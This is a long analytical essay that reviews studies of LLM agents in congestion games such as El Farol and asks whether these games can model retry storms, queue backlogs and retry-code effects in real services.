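In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win.

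Reaching the right average takes no intelligence. As Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol*, customers who each go at random with probability 0.6 also fill 60 seats on average. It is harder to keep attendance near 60 every week. They measure the swings by

$$\sigma^2 = \langle (A - L)^2 \rangle,$$

the average squared gap between attendance *A* and the number of seats *L*. In some of their simulations, customers who learned from past attendance did worse than customers who chose at random, especially when they remembered only a few weeks.

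Language models' choices can also average out to the right split while swinging widely from round to round. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. Over a whole game, each route got about half the traffic. But when the prompt contained a full transcript of earlier rounds, the less busy route carried about 15 percent of the agents in an average round. When the prompt contained a short summary instead, that route carried about 40 percent, close to the 41 percent expected if each agent had flipped a coin.

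### What random choice would achieve

Random choice is therefore a useful baseline. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, calculate how often *N* agents would overload a resource with room for *C* of them if each went independently with probability *p* = *C*/*N*. On average, exactly *C* agents go. The chance that more than *C* go is

$$P(A > C) = \sum_{a=C+1}^{N} \binom{N}{a}\, p^a (1-p)^{N-a}.$$

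With three agents and one place, *p* is 1/3. Exactly two agents go with probability 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) = 6/27, and all three go with probability 1/27, so the overload rate is 7/27, or 25.9 percent. With four agents and two places, *p* is 1/2 and there are 16 equally likely outcomes. Three agents go in four of them and all four go in one, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25 percent.

### Four agents and two places

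Mori and Johnson's February 2026 study covers 43 runs with 154 agents in total. Each run lasted 30 to 100 rounds and had three or four agents, with room for one or two. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent knew the number of players and the capacity, saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds, and had one of six personalities, such as optimist, contrarian or risk-averse. The agents could not communicate.

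With four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Both did much worse than the random baseline of 31.25 percent.

But the baseline serves a different goal from the one the models were given. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own score, not to prevent overload. An agent scored +1 if it went and there was room, or if it stayed away and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it scored −1, so an agent lost as much by staying away when there was room as by going when the resource was overloaded.

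It is possible to work out what selfish players would do under these rules. An agent that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, and an agent that stays away wins only if all three go. If the others each go with probability *p*, the two moves are equally good when

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.65. Four players who all chose independently with that probability would overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than this, so their result needs no special explanation. Only the larger models' result does. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the best strategy for scoring points can differ from the safest one, but they calculate this only for three agents and one place.

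They also warn that the comparison of model sizes isn't fully controlled. The 43 runs also differ in the number of agents, the capacity, the personalities and how the researchers added randomness, and there are no significance tests for the gap between model sizes. Personality alone had a very large effect. In groups of three larger-model agents with one place, overload was 25 percent when all were risk-averse, 70 percent when all were contrarians, 81 percent when all followed trends and 89 percent when all were optimists. A different mix of personalities could easily account for the 19-point gap between larger and smaller models.

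The study also sorts the agents into three types. About 48 percent went in most rounds, 27 percent went a little more than half the time, and 25 percent rarely went. Mori and Johnson call these types tribes, but the analysis pools agents from separate runs, so it doesn't show that factions formed within any group.

The headline result, that 72.5 percent of rounds are overloaded, conflicts with another figure in the paper. In a set of four-agent runs with larger models, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to the middle type, whose members took part in an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. At least three of the four agents go in each overloaded round, so at a 72.5 percent overload rate the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. The two results can't both describe the same runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

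### Do the agents fail because they reason alike?

Mori and Johnson's explanation is that models with similar training read the same short history and draw the same conclusion. If the bar was empty for two rounds, for example, they may all expect it to be empty again and all go. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' moves, the variance of attendance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

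With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large as with independent agents. When average attendance equals capacity, larger swings usually mean more overloads.

The formula is correct, but correlation can't explain the whole result, because it makes attendance vary more without changing the average. If four agents always made the same choice and average attendance was two, they would all go half the time, and the overload rate would be 50 percent. Each overload involves at least three agents, so a rate of 72.5 percent requires an average attendance of at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2. The larger models must therefore also have gone too often.

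The study's own measure of correlation gives the explanation little support. A score of 3 means that three agents' moves are uncorrelated. The groups with a single personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and a control group of coin-flippers scored 2.80, so the models' moves were no more correlated than coin flips. Mori and Johnson caution that this measure can miss agents who all go almost every round. But such agents can cause an overload without reacting to the same history in the same way. Three independent agents who each go 80 percent of the time overload a single place in 90 percent of rounds, which is about what the optimists did. The models may share a bias towards going, which is different from moving together in response to events.

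### Better evidence that copies of a model move together

Other experiments show this more clearly because they change what the agents see and leave the rest of the game alone. In one, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. If a share *s* of the agents takes one road, the average travel time in minutes is

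$$T = 60 + 160\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

An even split takes 60 minutes, and coin flips would average 60.8. The agents saw their own recent travel times and, in three of the four conditions, a daily message:

| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

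Without a message, nearly every agent changed roads every day. In one run, the agents split 29 to 21 in the second round. All 29 on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 ended up on the same road. With the warning, about 96 percent of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

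A second experiment separates correlation between agents' choices from bias in each agent's choice. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide once whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one-third participation. If each agent took part independently with probability 1/3, all four would make the same choice in 21 percent of groups, or (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴. When the four prompts contained the same random identifier, 91 percent of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. When each agent had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as independent agents would.

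Average participation hardly changed between the two conditions, so excess participation alone does not explain the problem. The models seem to have treated the identifier as a number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of its range, so agents that shared an identifier all made the same choice. Telling them to choose independently and at random reduced the problem, but 61 and 69 percent of groups were still unanimous.

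### Two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the experiment closest to agents on a real network. Sixteen agents each have one job and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. When both servers work, A can process six jobs a round and B two. If a server receives more jobs than it can process, it picks at random which to accept, and the rejected agents have to choose again.

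With GPT-6 Luna and a public count of the last round's requests, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups chose A. The ten in each group that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all moved back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and jobs finished sooner.

In the main tests, server A failed and later recovered. Code made the choices in the early rounds, so every group reached the last round with nine unfinished jobs, and the agents saw a record showing that A had just completed a request. The two servers could finish eight of the nine jobs. If each agent independently chose A with the best probability, 0.74, the group would finish 7.4 jobs on average. Four of the five models sent almost every request to A and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to the smaller server and finished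 4.9.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without explaining it. When the nine agents in a group had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini each finished an average of 7.25 jobs. When all nine had the same number, Sol finished 5.1 and Gemini 5.5. Both conditions used the same set of numbers, and the overall share of requests to A was nearly the same, so the difference came from how requests were split within each group.

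The different numbers worked much like jitter in retry code, but only for some models. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every request to A, and GPT-6 Luna sent nearly all of them there. But when the researchers left only six jobs, or gave the agents one more round, the Haiku and Luna agents lost nothing by all choosing A.

### Groups that settle down

Some groups of models find a stable split. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 simulated commuters all took the same route on the first day. After six days of adjustment, 15 used one route and 25 the other, both routes took 65 minutes, and the commuters stayed on their routes. The routes had different travel times when empty, and some agents kept to their usual route out of habit, which probably helped prevent everyone from switching at once.

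Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could exchange messages with nearby agents, and each query returned a message, a short memory and one step. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The prompt set no task and gave no score, but the agents still went to the bar. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above the threshold.

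The bar was therefore a little too full most of the time, but attendance didn't swing between everyone and no one. Agents inside the bar chose to stay put in 76.5 percent of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4 percent when it was crowded. Attendance may have been steadier because the agents had different positions and memories, could talk, and needed many steps to enter or leave, but the study doesn't separate these effects.

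People also tend to spread out. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the road game to 240 people in groups of 20, average travel time was about 62 minutes with or without the warning, the same as if each person had flipped a coin. Some people usually took the road named in the message and others usually avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. In a group number-guessing game, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that only human groups had players who never changed their guess.

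Mixing people with agents helped the people more than the agents. When 15 agents and five people shared the two roads, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road the agents avoided.

### How much depends on the prompt and the model

Small changes to these experiments can reverse the results. GPT-5.4 mini was close to balance when told which road had been less crowded, but GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road with or without the warning. The warning added only three to five minutes for models from Anthropic and Google. In a different game, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries of the other agents' positions but not when given histograms. Claude agents synchronized with histograms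 but not with summaries when the influence between agents was strong.

Researchers may also adjust a game until it produces the expected behaviour. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran El Farol for 20 rounds with ten copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Letting agents see more of each other's past moves tended to lower the group's total score. But the researchers had first changed the bar's capacity and described the bar as the desirable choice, because otherwise the agents all tended to stay at home. Their result shows how information affects a group that already swings between crowding and emptiness, but not how often a group of models would behave that way.

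### What the studies claim about real infrastructure

Mori and Johnson write that their framework applies directly to building management and other infrastructure. They advise against relying on a language model's reasoning alone for real-time congestion control. In their experiments, small groups of the tested models, playing for points under this payoff rule, overloaded a resource more often than a random rule designed to match its capacity. They also suggest that smaller models may be safer, but the data don't support choosing them because the comparison between models was uncontrolled. Their other suggestion is that a model should set the probability of a request and code should then make the random draw. This has better support, because agents with different random inputs shared capacity more evenly in the later experiments.

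In a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) makes more specific claims on a weaker basis. Seven agents, running on very small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, competed for one to six places over 500 rounds. Groups with different models and the ability to learn had more overloads than the simplest group when places were scarce, and fewer when there was room for more than about half the agents. Johnson concludes from this that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical, cheap software in all the cars.

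In this experiment, however, the language models only predicted the next attendance figure from a list of earlier ones. Code converted each prediction into a probability, adjusted it for the agent's assigned tendency to follow or oppose the forecast, and drew the action at random. Agents in the simplest group used no language model's forecast and attended with probability *C*/*N*, the capacity divided by the number of agents. The paper assumes that real devices know neither number. The advice about charging stations therefore rests on random choices whose probability was set using information that real devices are assumed to lack. Johnson also cites the earlier finding that larger models did worse, without mentioning that the comparison was uncontrolled.

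Ezaki and colleagues draw more modest conclusions from the server experiment. They recommend testing agents in groups as well as singly, and giving agents different inputs or roles when they share a resource. Their data support these recommendations for the models they tested, in a simulation where rejected jobs never queue at the server.

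## Can a game with one choice per round show a retry storm?

A retry storm can occur only if requests persist after the server fails to answer them. In the standard game, only the players' memories carry over from one round to the next. In Mori and Johnson's version, each round starts with full capacity and no unserved requests, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

A real service differs in ways that matter for congestion:

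| Feature | Standard game | Real service |
|---|---|---|
| Unserved requests | Disappear at the end of the round | Wait in a queue or return as retries |
| Timeouts | None, because every player learns the result | Clients may give up while the server is still working |
| Duplicate work | None, because each player sends at most one request a round | The server may process several copies of one request |
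| Useful capacity | Full again in every new round | Can stay low for as long as a backlog lasts |
| Time | Everyone moves at once, in rounds | Requests arrive at any moment |
| Clients | 3 to 50 in most experiments with language models | Often thousands or millions |

The game includes a crude loss of capacity, but the loss lasts only one round. If three players go when there are two places, all three lose, although a real server might still answer two of them.

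Some experiments come closer to a real service. In the two-server test by Ezaki and colleagues, rejected agents kept their jobs and had to choose again. But no new jobs arrived, so the number of unfinished jobs could never grow.

### Adding a backlog to the game

Let *C* be the number of requests a server can answer in a round, *A*(*t*) the number that arrive in round *t*, and *B*(*t*) the backlog, meaning the requests still waiting from earlier rounds. The backlog at the start of the next round is

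$$B(t+1) = \max(0,\; B(t) + A(t) - C).$$

*B* can't fall below zero, because a server can't save unused capacity for later. The standard game in effect resets *B* to zero after every round.

Suppose the server can answer 10 requests a round and normally receives 9. In one round, 20 extra requests arrive, for a total of 29. Under the standard rules, the 19 requests above capacity disappear, so the overload lasts one round. If the game keeps a backlog, those 19 requests wait. Each later round has room for only one of them besides the 9 new requests, so the server takes 19 more rounds to catch up.

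The server can recover in this case, though slowly, because all its work is useful. If clients time out and send copies, the server spends some of its work answering requests that nobody is waiting for. Let *B* count only the distinct requests that clients still want answered, and let *u* be the share of the server's work that answers them. The useful capacity is then *uC*. If half the work goes to abandoned duplicates, the useful capacity is 5 and the backlog grows by 4 requests a round. After 19 rounds, when it would otherwise have cleared, the backlog reaches 95. Even 10 percent waste would prevent recovery, because a useful capacity of 9 only matches the number of new requests each round.

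The timeout determines whether the waste begins. With 19 requests waiting, a new request waits about two rounds. If clients waited three rounds before giving up, they would send no duplicates and the backlog would clear. If half the work instead becomes useless whenever more than 10 requests are waiting, a shock of 11 extra requests leaves a backlog of 10, which clears in ten rounds. A shock of 12 leaves a backlog of 11, which grows by 4 a round until someone intervenes. One more request in a single round therefore turns a brief overload into a metastable failure, even if clients behave the same way in every other round.

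### What players' memory can still produce

An overload can also outlast its trigger in the standard game, because players remember a crowded round and may respond with choices that crowd the next one. Something like this happened in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, where a warning that others might switch kept nearly all the agents on the crowded road.

Such an overload lasts only while the players choose badly in every round, and they could end it at once by choosing differently. In the backlog example, a single round causes the damage, and the server needs 19 rounds to recover even if demand returns to normal immediately. It would still need two rounds if all clients stopped sending new requests.

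The standard game also limits the size of an overload. Four players competing for two places can demand at most twice the resource's capacity, whereas ten retries per request can multiply a service's load by eleven. The game usually rewards players for avoiding congestion, since a player who expects another crowded round scores a point by staying away. Retry code instead responds to a failed request by sending it again.

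For the same reason, the share of overloaded rounds in a game poorly predicts what would happen at a service. The overload rate of Mori and Johnson's larger models implies an average attendance of at least 2.175 for two places. If a server answered two requests in every round and the others waited, the backlog would grow by at least 0.175 requests a round on average, or more than 17 over 100 rounds.

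The random rule that Mori and Johnson use as a safe baseline would fail too, because its average attendance exactly equals capacity. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) point out in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* that when arrivals match capacity at a single queue, the expected backlog grows with the square root of time. For four agents who each go with probability one half, the backlog equation gives an average of about 7 waiting requests after 100 rounds and 15 after 400. To keep the backlog bounded, the agents would have to go somewhat less often than they do under the baseline.

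### What the game captures

The game models *A*(*t*), the term in the backlog equation for the number of requests that arrive together. Agents that reason alike can send requests at the same time, much as clients without jitter do. Mori and Johnson conclude that "unpredictability is not noise but a safety mechanism". A game can therefore show how 20 extra requests arrive in one round, but not how long the resulting overload lasts.

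Rounds exaggerate synchrony, because every agent that goes in a round arrives at once, while real agents that make the same choice may act seconds or minutes apart. Rounds also hide bursts. If a round represents a minute, ten requests in the first second count the same as ten spread over the minute, and backoff waits of one, two or four seconds have no effect. Alvaro and colleagues avoid the problem with a continuous-time Markov chain, a model in which the system can change state at any moment, after a random wait.

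The number of agents matters because independent choices average out in large groups. With four agents that each go with probability one half, attendance typically differs from its average by 50 percent. With 4,000 agents, the typical difference is 1.6 percent, so chance alone would rarely cause a serious overload. But if agents tend slightly to move together, with a correlation of just 0.01 between any two agents' moves, the typical difference among 4,000 agents rises to 10 percent. In a group of four, the same correlation would increase the difference by less than one percentage point, and 100 rounds would almost certainly be too few to detect the increase.

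A better model does not need to include every client or server. Alvaro and colleagues' model has no individual clients, and when they applied their tools to industrial systems, they could reproduce many metastability problems by modelling three or fewer servers and queues. They did have to calibrate the model against a detailed simulation. In their example with a nine-second timeout, the simplified model matched the simulation best when its timeout was set to 10.54 seconds.

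### Games in which refused requests come back

*Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023) traces the game theory of queues to a 1969 model by Naor, in which arriving customers decide whether to join a queue or leave. Repeated games in which unserved requests carry over to later rounds are more recent.

Gaitonde and Tardos built such a game to represent routers sending data packets. In each step, router *i* receives a new packet with probability λᵢ. Every router that has a packet sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Server *j* attempts only the oldest packet it receives and succeeds with probability μⱼ. Every packet that doesn't get through returns to its router, which sends it again in a later step. A router learns only whether its own packet got through.

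Gaitonde and Tardos assume that the routers learn from experience well enough to have "no regret". This means that over a long period, a router does about as well as it would have done by always using the single best server, given what the other routers did. They then ask how much capacity keeps the expected backlog bounded. Number the routers from the busiest to the least busy and the servers from the fastest to the slowest. The backlog stays bounded if, for every *k* up to the number of routers,

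$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_k).$$

A central scheduler does not need the factor of one half, so independent learners need up to twice as much capacity as a coordinated system.

They prove that no smaller factor is enough in general. Suppose ten routers each receive a packet in 11 percent of steps, and they share one server that always succeeds and nine that succeed 9 percent of the time. If every router uses the fast server, each gets a packet through in about 10 percent of steps. A router that switched to a slow server would get a packet through in only 9 percent of steps, so none gains by switching. But 1.1 packets arrive per step on average and the fast server handles only one, so the backlog grows while the other nine servers are idle. In this example the servers' total capacity is about 1.65 times the arrival rate, and with more routers the ratio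 approaches two.

The rule for choosing among packets is just as important. If servers chose packets at random instead of taking the oldest, no fixed factor would be enough, because the capacity needed could grow with the number of routers. Routers with little traffic can crowd the best servers and leave the busiest routers with too little service. When the oldest packet goes first, a router that has fallen behind gets priority.

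This seems to conflict with Farahbakhsh and colleagues' finding that a retry storm disappears when the server answers first attempts before retries, but the routers' game has no timeouts or duplicates. An old packet in the game is still wanted and exists in only one copy, so serving it is always useful. In a retry storm, clients have often abandoned the oldest requests.

A second paper by Gaitonde and Tardos, *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), shows that the requirement falls when players look further ahead. Suppose two routers each receive a packet in 51 percent of steps and share two servers, a fast one that always succeeds and a slow one that succeeds 49 percent of the time. If both routers always use the fast server, each clears a packet in about 50 percent of steps, which seems better than the slow server's 49 percent. But together they receive 1.02 packets a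 step and clear only one, so their backlogs grow forever. If one router sometimes uses the slow server, both backlogs stay bounded. That router sends fewer packets to the fast server, but the ones it sends are older and so more often have priority.

In this version, each router chooses a fixed set of probabilities for using the servers and tries to minimise the long-run growth of its own backlog. The paper studies Nash equilibria, where no router can do better by changing its strategy alone. In every equilibrium, all the backlogs stay bounded if capacity is at least *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, times what a central scheduler would need. The routers are still selfish, but they judge a strategy by its long-run effect instead of its success in each step. An experimenter who scores a language model round by round rewards short-sighted play.

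*Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) adds a one-packet buffer to each server and lets servers choose at random among new arrivals. The buffers make slow servers much more useful. Suppose a router receives a packet in half of all steps and each server succeeds a third of the time. Without buffers, the router can use only one server per step, so it can't keep up however many servers there are. With buffers, two servers are enough if the router alternates between them.

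Abel and colleagues prove that a system of several competing routers stays stable if total capacity is more than three times total arrivals and each router receives packets in fewer than half of the steps. They also show that learning routers can need at least twice as much capacity as arrivals, but don't know whether three times is necessary. Their routers count a packet as a success once a server accepts it, even if the server hasn't processed it yet.

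These games include the backlog that El Farol lacks, but they still don't produce a retry storm. The routers choose where to send a packet, not how long to wait, and no server spends time on a packet that its sender has abandoned. The games need extra capacity because players crowd the best servers and leave others idle. Demand on the earlier 300-request server also had to be below half of capacity to guarantee recovery, but that was because each request could arrive twice.

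The 2023 paper does let players choose when to send. According to Abel and colleagues, its players can hold jobs back but incur a penalty if the jobs are unfinished when a period ends. If the penalty is large enough, the system is stable even when the players are selfish.

### Games about when to retry

In another group of games, players decide only when to retry. Several users share a communication channel, such as a radio frequency, that can carry one message at a time. If two or more users transmit in the same time slot, all their messages fail and they have to retry.

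*Strategic Contention Resolution with Limited Feedback* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2016) studies players who each have one message and want to deliver it as soon as possible. They know at the start how many players there are, but after that they learn only whether their own transmissions succeed, so a player who waits learns nothing. Similarly, a client that is backing off from an overloaded service receives no status codes.

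Christodoulou and colleagues define a backoff protocol as one in which a player's probability of transmitting depends only on how many times that player has failed so far. Exponential backoff is the best-known example. They prove that even with two players, no backoff protocol with a finite expected finishing time is an equilibrium. If everyone else follows such a protocol, a selfish player can do better by deviating from it.

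They did find another kind of equilibrium for two players. Each player transmits with probability 2/3 in the first slot and after every collision, and always transmits after a slot in which it waited. At the start, transmitting and waiting have the same expected delay, so neither player gains by deviating. On average, each message takes three slots to get through, twice as long as if the players had agreed to take turns.

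With more than two players, one equilibrium is for everyone to transmit in every slot. No message gets through, but no player can change that alone, because the others would still collide. This resembles a retry storm in which every client retries immediately and forever. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008) reaches a similar result for users who each choose one fixed probability of transmitting. In every equilibrium, at least one user always transmits, and the paper describes everyone doing so as the most likely outcome.

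The players can sometimes avoid this outcome. For more than two players, Christodoulou and colleagues describe an equilibrium with a deadline, after which anyone still waiting transmits in every slot. Everyone most likely finishes long before the deadline, in time proportional to the number of players. If several players miss the deadline, they block each other forever, so the expected finishing time is infinite.

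Transmission costs and feedback also change the incentives. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Selfish Transmitters Sharing a Common Channel* (2008), transmitting has a cost, and in some equilibria some users transmit while the others back off completely. *Strategic Contention Resolution in Multiple Channels* (2018) notes that the equilibrium on a single channel depends on the feedback players receive.

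Overload does more damage on a shared channel than on most servers. Two simultaneous messages are both lost, whereas a server that can answer ten requests may still answer ten when it receives twelve. Christodoulou and colleagues also give each player only one message, so new demand never adds to the congestion. But the games do contain retries, backoff and a collapse in useful work.

### Developers as the players

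Defenders of the single-decision game can reply that its players can be developers and operators rather than agents. They choose the number of retries, the backoff and the timeout. On this view, a move is a retry policy, which then applies to millions of requests. Aggressive retrying helps the client that uses it but adds load for everyone else, and game theory was made to study this kind of conflict.

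A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a server has capacity for 100 answers a second, receives 120 new requests a second, and uses a tenth as much capacity to refuse a request as to answer one. If nobody retries, it answers about 98 requests a second, so 81 percent succeed. Now suppose some clients retry up to ten times while the rest never retry, and every attempt is equally likely to fail. The results depend on how much of the demand comes from the clients that retry:

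| Share of demand that retries | Success for clients that retry | Success for the others |
|---|---|---|
| One small client | almost 100% | 81% |
| 40% | almost 100% | 65% |
| 60% | 55% | 7% |
| 100% | almost none | no such clients |

In the last case, the server can receive 1,320 attempts a second, and refusing them all would take more capacity than it has. A small client gains by retrying and hardly affects anyone else. But if all the small clients retry, almost no request succeeds, and no single one can fix that by giving up its own retries.

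The incentives change when a few developers control most of the clients. A developer whose program sends 60 percent of the requests would lower its own users' success rate from 81 to 55 percent by turning on ten retries. A developer with 40 percent would still gain if the others didn't retry. If two developers with 40 percent each turned on ten retries, almost no requests would succeed, so each would want to retry only if the other didn't.

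Akella, Seshan and colleagues analysed real network software in this way in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002). They asked whether the internet would remain stable if every sender adjusted TCP's congestion control for its own benefit. In their game, each player chooses how fast a connection speeds up after success and how sharply it slows down after a loss, which are the α and β of the AIMD rule. They used analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria.

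The efficiency of the equilibria depended on the rest of the software. They were reasonably efficient with Reno, an older version of TCP, and routers that drop packets only when their buffers are full. They were very inefficient with SACK, a newer way of recovering lost packets. A likely reason is that Reno recovers poorly when it loses several packets at once, so a greedy sender harms itself. With SACK, the sender can see exactly which packets are missing, so losses do less harm and a greedy sender gains more.

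Akella and colleagues also found that a simple change to the routers could restore efficiency. The change was based on CHOKe, which compares an arriving packet with a random one from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same connection. A sender with more packets in the queue therefore loses more of them.

This result supports treating developers as players, but not the assumption that aggressive behaviour always benefits them. Something similar may apply to agents. A client that keeps retrying after a 429 partly harms itself, but one that keeps retrying after a 529 mostly harms other customers.

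Changing what players choose can reverse the conclusion. *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) keeps TCP's rules fixed and lets each user choose how many connections to open at once. If all connections have the same delay, a user with *n* of the *N* open connections gets a share *n*/*N* of the capacity. If two users have one connection each and one of them opens nine more, that user's share rises from 50 to 91 percent. In the only equilibrium, everyone opens as many connections as possible. If that number has no limit, the amount of lost and resent data can become arbitrarily large compared with the best outcome.

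The loss of efficiency was bounded when Zhang and colleagues made users bear a cost for the data they sent. An agent that starts many subagents similarly gains a larger share of a busy service, unless a shared limit or a charge for each request restrains it.

In a more recent paper, *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) model a decision that companies actually face. Websites are the players, and each chooses between two congestion-control programs, the established CUBIC and Google's newer BBR. BBR usually gave a site more throughput, but its advantage shrank as more sites adopted it. Mishra and colleagues therefore predicted a stable mixture of the two, and their experiments matched the predicted mixtures.

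The prediction may not apply to agents' API calls. Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers, replied in a mailing-list discussion begun by Taht (2022) that the paper focuses on the steady state of large transfers. Short exchanges, such as web pages and calls from one program to another, behave differently. There seems to be no comparable study of how agent developers choose their retry settings.

The game only partly fits what is known about those settings. When Anthropic removed its cap on Claude Code's fallback retries, it accepted more load on its own service, which differs from shifting the burden to others.

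The game also explains little about mistakes. Nobody chose the VS Code loop that flooded GitHub's token service in August, or the endless compaction retries in Claude Code. A model of rational developers can help explain why they set a limit of ten retries instead of two, but it can't predict that a bug will remove the limit.

### Two separate objections

A game's rules can include the mechanisms behind a retry storm, so it is too broad to say that games in general can't show one. Gaitonde and Tardos's players have backlogs, Christodoulou and colleagues' players choose when to retry, and a server model can add timeouts and duplicates.

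The narrower objection is to treating a language model's one move per round as the load. In a deployed agent, the model may decide once to send a request, after which code sends it up to eleven times without asking the model again. An experimenter who asks the model "go or stay?" in every round gives it a decision that the retry code would make in deployment. The model's answers may accurately show how it would choose, but in an overload, code may send most of the requests.

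Adding a backlog to the game doesn't fully answer this objection. If the model still chooses every attempt, the experiment measures how patient the model is, not what happens when ten retries follow automatically. Automating every retry would also be a mistake, because the model often does decide whether to retry a failed website or tool. The experiment has to give each decision to whichever part of the agent makes it in practice.

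## How can the effect of the code be separated from that of the model?

The simplest way to measure the code's effect is to change the code while keeping the tasks and the model the same. Several teams ran tests close to this in 2026 and found that retry code could determine whether a group of agents finished its work. But almost none of the tests had a model deciding what to send, so they can't compare the code's effect with the model's.

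### Eleven agents and a shared scheduler

After losing three of eleven Claude Code agents that shared an API key, Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind, a proxy between the agents and the model's provider that leaves the agents' code unchanged. HiveMind tracks the provider's rate limits. It also limits how many requests are in progress at once, and lowers that limit when errors or delays increase. When a request fails, HiveMind retries it, so the agent gets a slower answer instead of an error.

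They tested it with scripted agents that each sent a series of requests to a mock API. With five agents, none failed, with or without HiveMind. With 10 to 50 agents, between 73 and 100 percent failed when they connected directly, and between 0 and 18 percent failed when they went through HiveMind. They then switched off parts of the proxy in a scenario with eleven agents:

| Parts of HiveMind in use | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
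|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| All except the limit on simultaneous requests | 0 |
| All except rate-limit tracking | 0 |
| All except automatic lowering of the limit | 1 |
| All except retries | 7 |
| Only the limit on simultaneous requests | 9 |

Agyemang and colleagues had expected the limit on simultaneous requests (admission control) to be enough. Instead, retries mattered most.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. A directly connected agent in these tests had no retry code of its own and failed at its first unrecoverable error, whereas Claude Code retries up to ten times. In the real incident, 3 of 11 agents failed, but in the simulation with 11 agents, 8 failed.

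Many of those simulated failures may also have been unrelated to congestion. In the eleven-agent scenario, the mock API made 13 percent of requests fail at random. An agent that sends seven requests and never retries would survive 0.87⁷, or 38 percent, of the time, even if no other agent were using the API. That is close to the 4 in 11 that survived without retries. Retries work well against random errors, so this result is weak evidence of how they affect an overload.

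The scenarios without random errors are better evidence about contention. With 10, 20 or 50 agents and a limit of 50 requests a minute, every directly connected agent failed, while at most 10 percent failed with HiveMind. Agyemang and colleagues blame random errors for the failures that remained in two other scenarios, but random errors can't explain the failures in these.

The counts are also small. With every part in use, HiveMind lost two of eleven agents in the main comparison but none in the ablation test of the same scenario. A difference of one or two agents between rows of the table is therefore not evidence that a part matters, but the increase to seven lost agents without retries is probably a real effect.

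Finally, when ten agents used a real model on a local server, none failed in either mode. Local servers queue excess requests instead of refusing them. So whether uncoordinated agents fail depends on the server's code as well as their own.

### When retries help

In HiveMind, retries kept most of the agents from failing, which complicates the idea that retries cause overload. HiveMind's retries differ in that they have to pass through the same limit as every other request. For Anthropic's API, that limit starts at five simultaneous requests, so fifty agents can't all retry at once. The mock API also behaved more like a rate limiter than an overloaded server, because it refused excess requests without losing capacity.

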